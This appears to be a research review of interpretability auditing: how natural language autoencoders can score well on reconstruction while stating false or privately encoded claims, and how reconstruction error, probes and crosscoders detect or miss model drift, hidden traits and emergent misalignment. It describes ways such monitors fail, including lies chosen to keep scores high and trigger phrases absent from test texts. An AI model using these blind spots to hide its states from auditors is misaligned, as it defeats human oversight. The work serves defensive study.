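Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 3 for legal texts and −3 for medical ones. The second is 1 if the model classifies the text as a likely test and −1 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally common, so the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10.

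In this example, the model suspects that a legal text is a test, and its activation is (3, 1). The explanation contains a correct claim about the topic and a second claim about the suspicion. The table gives the squared error for three reconstructors that treat the second claim differently.

| Treatment of the claim about suspicion | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
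| Takes it literally | 0 | 4 |
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses it | 4 | 0 |

Only the literal reconstructor rewards the verbalizer for being truthful. If the reconstructor ignores the claim about the suspicion, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.9 whether the claim is always right or always wrong. If the reconstructor reverses the claim, a verbalizer that is always wrong reaches an FVE of 1, and an auditor who believed its explanations would conclude the opposite of what the model represents.

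Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. Let σ be any one-to-one rule for replacing texts with other texts. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor R undoes the replacement before reading, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

Every reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but a human reader now sees different claims. Therefore, no threshold on FVE can guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. Denamganaï adds that truth and reconstruction might still be correlated in the NLAs that training actually produces, which only experiments can settle.

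Reconstruction error is especially likely to miss false claims about what an internal state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation with two parts. One identifies the state by the apologetic words that trigger it, such as "sorry", and the other describes it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the trigger words to locate the activation, in which case a false account of the state's purpose would score as well as the true one. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by altering the state and observing the model's output, because the accounts predict different behaviour.

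### An NLA that starts from falsehoods

An NLA's warm start uses another model's guesses about what the target might be thinking. In July 2026, researchers tested how much these guesses matter by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in what they asked Claude to write for the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the usual documents.

Two of the changes were controls that added something irrelevant. In one, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end its explanations this way, but reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. After 100 steps, 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6 percent did. The researchers attribute both declines to the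 150-token limit on explanations, because words that don't vary with the activation take up space that could help to reconstruct it.

The main experiment used false statements that vary with the activation. The researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. It still quoted the last word of the text correctly, as it almost always did.

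Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored how true each claim was of its text, allowing partial credit. The researchers call this score plausibility because nobody knows what the model actually computed.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
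| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final FVEs are almost equal, but one NLA makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap in reconstruction, but it did not make the false-start NLA much more truthful, and it made the ordinary one considerably less truthful. Denamganaï cites the result as a practical example of what the proof allows, although neither NLA is a simple relabelling of the other.

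The researchers suggest two reasons why false explanations can reconstruct well, and both could be right. One is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details, above all the quotation of the last token, where the activation comes from. An explanation typically has three paragraphs, and the third describes that token. Earlier work had found that deleting the third paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. The researchers also trained an NLA on third paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps.

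The other explanation is that the false claims are still correlated with the text. One test passage about strength training broke off at "exer". The false-start NLA described it as a book about designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation. There was no book, but the description still points towards exercise, and a reconstructor can learn to use that. There is less direct evidence for this explanation, but it would account for the contrast with Carthage, because training removes content that carries no information about the activation, and false claims can still carry a lot of information about it.

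### Reversing one claim at a time

The false-start experiment compares whole NLAs. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead asks which claims in an explanation the reconstruction depends on. The method changes one claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the text alone and rebuilds the activation. With r for the reconstruction score, z for the explanation and z′ for the altered version, the claim is *grounded* if

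r(z) − r(z′) > τ

where τ is a small threshold. The score r is based on cosine similarity and rescaled so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than a match with some other text's activation.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Halving or doubling the threshold left the share between 1.6 and 4.2 percent.

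The test is sensitive to invalid edits. Only 68 percent of the first language model's edits were valid, and the invalid ones, mostly because they changed too much text, inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The reported figures come from a second model, whose edits were 99 percent valid.

Dingeto calls the 2 percent a lower bound because the reconstruction score responds weakly even to content that the activation is known to hold. In a related check with a known topic, the score picked out the right topic only 28 percent of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5 percent, which is still small.

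The score depends mainly on the general meaning of the text. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation, or at least hard to read from it. Simple probes recovered such facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. If so, the verbalizer invents names and numbers that it can't get from the activation, and the score doesn't penalise it for doing so.

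### Private codes

An ungrounded claim corresponds to the reconstructor that ignores what the text says about suspicion. To look for a reconstructor that reverses what the text says, Dingeto built artificial stories with known right answers. Each story follows a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three details and before the last two, so it can't contain the activity or the ending, which haven't been chosen yet.

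In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94. The table lists the explanation's claims and how much the score fell when each was changed.

| Detail | Truth | Claim | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
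| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction relied on three false claims, and the only true one hardly affected it. Dingeto calls such wording a private code when only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer can use it. The oddest case is "paint", which must encode something else because the activation holds no information about the activity. All five NLAs that Dingeto trained in the standard way, three on these stories and two on stories set in a marketplace, developed private codes.

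An independent reconstructor, trained without seeing the verbalizer's output, detects these false explanations. It has learned what "market" ordinarily goes with, so when the verbalizer writes "market" for a forest activation, the reconstructor rebuilds a market activation, which doesn't match the original. In the two-claim example, the literal reconstructor is the independent one, and the error rises from 0 to 4 when it is given the always-wrong verbalizer's explanations.

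For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent with the original reconstructor to 8–23 percent with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall. The overall score dropped by between 0.17 and 0.38, which an auditor could measure without knowing the right answers.

Anthropic's paraphrasing and translation tests would probably have missed this kind of code, because a reconstructor that reads "market" as "forest" could do the same with the French "marché".

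Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two NLAs that Anthropic released, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a true account of a conversation and up to eight versions with one or two claims changed. A reconstructor then converted the NLA's explanation and all the accounts into activations, and the test selected the account whose activations were closest to the explanation's. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor identified the true account about as well as Qwen's own, which suggests that the explanations contain no private code that matters for this task. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did clearly better than Qwen's, but the advantage reversed when the true account was reworded. The evidence for codes outside the artificial stories is therefore mixed.

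### Training the model to stay readable

The verbalizer is hard to improve. When Dingeto rewarded it for grounded text, the reward rose because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, and the share of grounded claims didn't change. Picking the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

The remedy that Dingeto proposes changes the target model instead. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) attaches simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers during training. The loss becomes

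loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much the predictors count. They have to read certain facts from the activation, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. The facts come from the text itself, so neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor can influence them. Afterwards, the auditor discards the predictors and trains new probes to check that the content really is readable.

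With this method, new NLAs stated the chosen details of the artificial stories correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with predictors for whether each of 64 common words had occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. The table compares this model with a copy that had the same extra training without the predictors.

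| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the explanations that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe's AUROC for true against false claims | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same, for lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

RECAP gave the auditor a better way to check the verbalizer but did not repair it. More than half of the words in the explanations were still false, and some false wording remained grounded. In the last row, which is the most relevant to dishonest explanations, an adversary replaced true words with whichever false ones reduced the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 percent of the usual penalty for lying. The probe on the RECAP model still caught most of these lies, because editing the text doesn't alter the activation. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better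 than chance.

With 64 words, loss rose by about 0.014 bits per token, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.20 to 0.29 bits. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

The main limitation of RECAP is that someone has to choose the content in advance. The probe did no better than on the ordinary model for the next 64 most common words, which had no predictors. Word occurrence is easy to label automatically, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim has no such labels and might not know what to designate. RECAP also shows only that the model stores the designated content. Altering that content in the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may not use it.

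Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the reward and leave the target model as it is. Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If an explanation rules out the last two, the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the best single guess is no better than before and the ordinary reward gives the explanation no credit. Their method, Flow-NLA, also shows the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise, so ruling out two of the candidates earns credit.

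On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and reduced the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. The share fell from 84 to 72 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, from 78 to 61 on Gemma-3-12B and from 81 to 73 on Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims were still contradicted or unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new reward, like the old one, doesn't measure whether the text supports them.

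### How far this carries over to Claude

The proof applies to an NLA of any size, but the percentages come from models much smaller than Claude. The false-start and grounding experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the private codes appeared in tiny models trained only on template stories. Such a template forces the verbalizer to fill in five details whether or not it has the information, whereas Anthropic's verbalizers write free-form text.

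Larger models seem to help up to a point. Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, 83 percent for Gemma-3-12B, and 76 percent for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Qwen figure is close to that of the ordinary NLA in the false-start experiment, which used a different judge. The rate did not improve between 27 and 70 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone won't solve the problem, although those two models come from different families.

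Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better, particularly on broad themes, and its rate of false claims stayed flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. The decline in truthfulness may therefore be specific to smaller models or to how the NLAs were trained. But if better reconstruction made explanations more truthful, we would expect false or unsupported claims to become less common in both cases.

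In Anthropic's claim-deletion test, true claims mattered more to reconstruction on average than false ones, which is evidence that Claude's NLAs are more grounded than the 2 percent figure suggests. Šekrst and Geld give this result less weight because related false claims also mattered more than unrelated ones. They argue that the score measures how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, and that true claims about the text tend to be closest.

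Anthropic's rhyme experiment is better evidence against private codes. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, the model shifted towards rhymes with "mouse". If "rabbit" had been a code for something else, the edit should have pushed the model somewhere unrelated. The result supports the ordinary meaning of the edited words, but is little evidence about the rest of the explanation.

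False details matter less for auditing if a reader can still tell a true account from a false one. In Denamganaï's test with rival accounts, a language model that read the explanations could usually tell which conversation they came from. When it had to reject rivals with one or two altered claims, the explanations closed only 12 percent of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, measured from its score when given the explanation of a different conversation. Reading the conversation itself closed more than 90 percent.

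Denamganaï also tested a fact that cannot be determined from the conversation, which is whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it for comparison. A linear probe on the activation could partly predict whether the hint had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. The more than a thousand explanations at the same position described the question and its topic, but none mentioned the hint.

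## Detecting drift from a reference model

After an audit, developers usually fine-tune the language model for new tasks, compress it to save memory or train it on more text. Any of these changes can alter the activations that the auditor has learned to read. A rise in an autoencoder's reconstruction error might reveal that a later version of the model has drifted from the audited one, even if a low error doesn't establish that the autoencoder found the right features in the audited version.

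### A changed model on fixed inputs

An autoencoder's error can rise because the inputs have changed or because the model has. When Chang and colleagues placed a second macaque's cells on a map of the first animal's, the map stayed fixed and the data changed. Drift is the opposite case, in which the same inputs produce different activations because someone has altered the model. To test for it, the auditor keeps the inputs fixed:

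1. Train an autoencoder on the reference model's activations at one layer, and measure its error on held-out texts.
2. Run the later version of the model on the same held-out texts and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Encode and decode these activations with the old autoencoder, without training it any further, and compare the two errors.

In the frozen-dictionary test, the auditor measures the reference model and the later version on the same conversations. If the auditor measured the reference on last year's conversations and the later version on this year's, a new topic among users could raise the reconstruction error even if the model had not changed.

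An auditor who still has the reference model can subtract its activations from the new ones, which detects every change on those texts. The frozen dictionary tests only whether tools built for the reference still fit the later version. It also works when the reference model is no longer available, since the auditor needs only the old autoencoder and its error on the reference model.

### The staleness penalty

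Gupte and colleagues derive how much error a frozen dictionary adds in the simplest case, a linear autoencoder that keeps k directions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the later model's activations. P₀ is the projection onto the best k directions for the reference model, and P is the projection onto the best k directions for the later one. By the formula for PCA, the errors are

frozen error = tr[(I − P₀)Σ] and adapted error = tr[(I − P)Σ]

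Subtracting the adapted error from the frozen one leaves the staleness penalty:

S = tr[(P − P₀)Σ]

The penalty can't be negative, because no other choice of k directions has a lower error than P.

Suppose the reference model's activations have two uncorrelated directions with variances 4 and 1, and the dictionary keeps the direction with variance 4. Its error is 1. An update then turns all the activations by 30 degrees. The variance along the old direction becomes

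4 cos² 30° + 1 sin² 30° = 3 + 0.25 = 3.25

The total variance is still 5, so the frozen dictionary's error rises to 5 − 3.25 = 1.75. A new dictionary would align with the rotated activations and still have an error of 1, so the penalty is 1.75 − 1 = 0.75.

With more directions, the penalty depends on the angles θ₁ to θ_k between the old and new subspaces. Gupte and colleagues prove that

γ (sin² θ₁ + … + sin² θ_k) ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)(sin² θ₁ + … + sin² θ_k)

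where γ is the gap between the smallest variance that the new dictionary keeps and the largest that it discards, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest variances overall. In the example, both gaps are 3, so the penalty is exactly 3 × 0.25. If the variances had been 4 and 3.9, the same turn would have cost only 0.025. Directions can therefore move a long way without much effect on the error if their variances are similar.

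The table applies other changes to the same example.

| Change in the later model | Frozen error | Adapted error | Penalty | Frozen FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Turn of 30° | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Turn of 90° | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Added noise of variance 1 in every direction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Variance along the kept direction grows from 4 to 400 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.998 |

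The added noise doubles the frozen error, but the dictionary isn't stale, since no other direction would do better. Gupte and colleagues make the same point about any equal growth in variance. An auditor who sees the frozen error rise should therefore adapt a copy of the dictionary to the later model. The auditor has reason to think that the directions have moved only if the error then comes back down.

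### Changes that do not raise the error

In the last row of the table, activations have become ten times as long along the kept direction. The frozen error hasn't changed, and the FVE has gone up. An auditor who watched only the FVE would conclude that the old dictionary fitted the later model better than the model it was made for.

In anomaly detection, engineers train an autoencoder on normal data, such as images of products without defects, and treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. But an anomalous input can also have a low error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild points arbitrarily far from all the training data. For example, if the normal points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a code that records the position along the diagonal also rebuilds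 (1000, 1000) exactly. They also show that an autoencoder with a ReLU can fail in the same way, and find similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders trained on artificial data and on real images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs with low error, and advises against reading the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

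A model can also drift entirely within the subspace that the dictionary covers. Take the earlier data with variances 6, 3 and 1, and a dictionary that keeps the first two directions, "French" and "law". Suppose an update swaps them, so that French texts produce activations along the old "law" direction and legal texts along the old "French" one. The dictionary still discards only the direction with variance 1, so the error and the FVE stay the same. But the entry the auditor labelled "French" now measures legal content. A sparse code doesn't prevent this, because each text needs as many active latents after the swap as before.

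The error can even fall when the model loses a property. If the model uses the direction with variance 1 to represent that it is being tested, an update that removes this representation lowers the frozen error from 1 to 0.

### Five generations of training on a model's own text

Gupte and colleagues tested the frozen dictionary on training that uses text written by older language models. Developers may find such training hard to avoid, and it is becoming more common as this text spreads across the web. In the extreme version, called self-consuming training, each generation of a model learns only from text that the previous generation wrote.

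The experiment ran five generations of self-training with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each on about 5 million tokens. Each model had a control that started from the same weights and had the same amount of training, but on fresh human-written text each time. The controls were needed because any further training can change a model, and Pythia's control also got worse at predicting held-out text, though it levelled off after a few generations. By the fifth generation, the self-trained models' loss on real text exceeded the controls' by about 1.1 bits per token for Pythia and 0.55 for Gemma.

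On Pythia, the frozen SAE performed worse on the self-trained model than on the control, and the gap grew steadily over the generations. This held for three dictionary sizes and three SAE designs, and the gap was largest for the widest dictionary. The average number of active latents also moved away from the control's. On Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12, and large and growing at layer 19, so an auditor who monitored only an early layer would have seen little of it.

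They then continued training the original SAE on each generation's activations, which removed most of the gap in reconstruction. In the linear analysis,

gap with frozen dictionary − gap with adapted dictionaries = S(self-trained) − S(control)

If the gap closes after adaptation, it came from directions that moved further in the self-trained model than in the control. Adaptation would not have closed the gap if the self-trained model's activations had only become harder to compress.

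The individual latents did not recover as well. Gupte and colleagues trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the profession of the person it describes. On Pythia, after the SAE had adapted, probes limited to the one, two or five most relevant latents still did worse than the control's, and the gap was largest with a single latent. Probes that used every latent did about as well as the control's. The information was still in the code but had spread over more latents, which by the rotation argument can happen without any change in reconstruction.

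On Gemma, adaptation largely repaired the probes as well. Tests that switched off selected latents gave mixed results on both models. So the damage to single latents is not inevitable, but an auditor who adapts a dictionary until its error looks normal still has to recheck the old labels.

Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once, so their error bars cover variation in adapting the SAEs but not in training the models. They also trained Gemma at a lower numerical precision, which can round very small updates to zero, so effect sizes are hard to compare between the two models.

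### Fine-tuned models under a frozen dictionary

Ordinary fine-tuning is a more common reason for a model to change. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs often transfer from a base model to its chat version, but they don't always transfer. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They trained an SAE on the original model's image vectors and applied it unchanged to several fine-tuned versions.

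The table gives their results. "Features kept" is the share of the original model's SAE features that the frozen SAE still finds in the new version. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' activations without an autoencoder. It equals 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

| Version of CLIP | FVU, frozen SAE | Features kept | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
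| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the vectors | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the frozen SAE did worse than a constant guess, so the test clearly detected the drift. The test missed the drift in the last row, where the penalty on squared distance kept the error almost unchanged and CKA at 1.00, even though a third of the original features were no longer in use. Some of that loss may be less serious than it sounds, because a tiny change in an activation can push a latent in or out of the top k.

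*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a language model, but measures latents instead of reconstruction error. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through frozen SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope 2. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and between their latents, on the same held-out texts.

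| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The training was short, with 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks and only 50 for the last. As in Gupte and colleagues' experiment, the later layer changed more.

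Chopra interprets the gap between activations and latents as hidden rewriting that can't be seen by comparing raw activations, but part of the gap may come from the measures themselves. A cosine of 0.96 can seem to indicate less change than there is, since the component of the new activation perpendicular to the old one still has 28 percent of the new activation's length. If a few directions dominate the activations, as Delisle and Tan found in many models, the cosine can also stay high while the other directions change a lot. Comparing latents can instead overstate change, because a small movement across a threshold can turn a latent on or off.

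### Probes that stop working

Drift also affects probes, and the way they fail helps distinguish information that has moved within the model from information that has been lost. Dingeto fitted probes to small models during training, then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed near chance for all three random seeds. An auditor relying on them would have thought the models no longer represented the probed properties.

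A linear probe multiplies the activation by a fixed set of weights, so it fails if the property moves to a different direction, even when the new model still encodes that property. The repair is to run both versions of the model on the same texts and fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from the new activations to the old ones. Fitting the map needs no labels because the old activations are the target. The original probe then reads the mapped activations. Dingeto fitted the map on about 7,000 pairs and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, which included pairs of models trained separately from different seeds.

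Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing along about 16 to 64 more directions. Real drift is therefore more complicated than the 30-degree turn in the example, but a linear map can still undo it.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in larger models. He trained probes for four safety-related properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them without retraining after 12 kinds of model update. He counted a probe as stale if its AUROC had dropped by at least 0.05.

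| Kind of update | Share of probes that became stale |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits) | 1–3% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 43% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% |

How often probes became stale also depended on the property they detected. Probes for personal information became stale in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with less variance, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. If so, those directions also contribute little to reconstruction error.

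In a separate test, realignment with an affine map repaired all 111 stale probes. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but many probes did much better. Probes for personal information returned to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the map's flexibility alone does not explain the repairs.

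Realignment doesn't always recover everything. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied models that learn a series of image tasks and tend to forget the earlier ones. A linear map restored most of the old probes' performance, but some of the loss remained under all but one of the training methods, which suggests that some information was lost. Training a new probe with labels is a useful check. If the new probe succeeds, the property has only moved. If it also fails, the property is no longer linearly readable, as happened when Dingeto removed the predictors that had kept chosen words readable.

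### Comparing two models directly

CKA avoids a frozen dictionary by asking whether the two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same inputs, one row per input, with the means subtracted. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Turning all the activations by 30 degrees leaves CKA at 1, although it raises the frozen dictionary's error from 1 to 1.75. A CKA of 1 with a high frozen error thus suggests that the model has kept its structure and only the auditor's tools need realignment.

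CKA gives even more weight to high-variance directions than reconstruction error does. If an update replaces the third property in the data with variances 6, 3 and 1 by unrelated noise of the same variance, CKA is

(6² + 3²) / (6² + 3² + 1²) = 45/46 = 0.98

The model has completely lost the property, but CKA has barely changed. The frozen two-direction dictionary doesn't detect the loss either, because its error stays at exactly 1.

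A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, gives more detail. It has one shared code z but a separate decoder for each model, so each latent has a decoder vector in each model. If a latent's vector is close to zero in the original model but has substantial length in the fine-tuned one, the latent probably represents something that fine-tuning introduced.

Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding narrow changes, for a reason that also applies to the frozen dictionary. As Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain, a narrow change is rare and small, so it contributes little to the reconstruction loss, and the limited number of active latents goes to features that both models share. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations. With a for the original model's activation and b for the fine-tuned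 one's, it is

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²

where W_base and W_ft are the two decoders. Only latents outside a designated shared group may help to predict the difference. The training data also include replies that each model wrote, which bring out differences in behaviour.

Researchers tested a newer kind of crosscoder on ten models that had been deliberately fine-tuned to have a hidden trait, such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they inspected the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version and found some that strengthened or weakened the trait when added or subtracted. Earlier crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects. But the explained variance of the two kinds of crosscoder typically differed by only one or two percentage points, so reconstruction gave almost no indication of which one had found the trait.

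Crosscoders can also compare models with no common ancestor, for which a frozen dictionary makes no sense. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model alone and shares others between the two. It compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found a Qwen-specific latent that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and a Llama-specific latent that controls claims of American exceptionalism.

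One can compare a long series of model versions by training a single SAE on their pooled activations. Each latent then keeps the same direction across versions, so one can track how its average activation changes. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* to study successive versions of a small Qwen model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Most of the change was in about ten latents, and the largest shift was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The latents that became more active responded mainly to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

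They then added those latents' directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the 17.5 percent that training had achieved. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics therefore came from formatting. An auditor could not have learned this from the size of a reconstruction error. However, the method requires retraining the SAE for each new version, and the SAE can still miss changes too rare to affect its loss.

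### Drift without harm

An auditor also wants to know whether a change is dangerous. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this effect from activations in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

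They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing activations under system prompts that encouraged each trait with activations under prompts that discouraged it. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They used these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, with a regression model fitted to earlier runs in which they had measured the misbehaviour. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured rate was above 6 percent. The table compares the method with others on 468 checkpoints from unfamiliar datasets.

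| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents, best version | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE baseline used shifts in latents, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a frozen dictionary's reconstruction error would have worked. Distance was a fairly good signal in this comparison because the dangerous datasets also tended to move the models further.

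A matched experiment by Nghiem and colleagues separated drift from misalignment. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and another on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4 percent of the time, and the harmless ones at most 0.46 percent. Yet the harmless training moved Llama 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen 65 percent as far. In another comparison, two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time and the other 29 percent.

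The trait monitor avoids this confusion by learning from labelled examples of dangerous training, but the main attraction of reconstruction error is that it doesn't need them. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor without the three harmful-advice datasets, it missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous, raised the miss rate to 68 percent. The original monitor also missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the models' weights instead of using LoRA and kept the same threshold.

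### Reading an alarm and reading silence

If a frozen dictionary's reconstruction error rises on fixed inputs and falls again once the dictionary adapts, the auditor has good evidence that the later model's activations no longer fit the old directions. The auditor should then stop relying on old labels and probes until someone has checked them. But harmless fine-tuning or an update that repairs a fault can produce the same pattern. If Anthropic had kept a frozen dictionary for the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in Russian, retraining the model to stop doing so could have raised the error too.

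The alarm threshold should depend on how much reconstruction error rises after ordinary updates. An auditor can estimate this by applying the frozen dictionary to several versions of the model that have had routine training, like the control trained on real text. Without this estimate, a threshold low enough to catch a narrow change might trigger an alarm after every update.

If the error doesn't rise, the dictionary still reconstructs the activations on the test inputs about as well as before, on average. The model's features may still have swapped directions within the dictionary's range or grown much stronger. The model could also have learned to respond to a secret trigger phrase that is missing from the test texts, or too rare in them to affect the average. An auditor who suspects a particular change should therefore include texts likely to provoke it and report the errors on those texts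 separately.

How well these methods work on the largest models is less clear. Gupte and colleagues tested models of up to about 2 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work. Duan tested up to 7 billion, and Nghiem and colleagues up to 14 billion. The trait monitor did not transfer reliably to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without recalibration, the version that had done best on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration on the Qwen model's own data, the miss rate was 16.4 percent.

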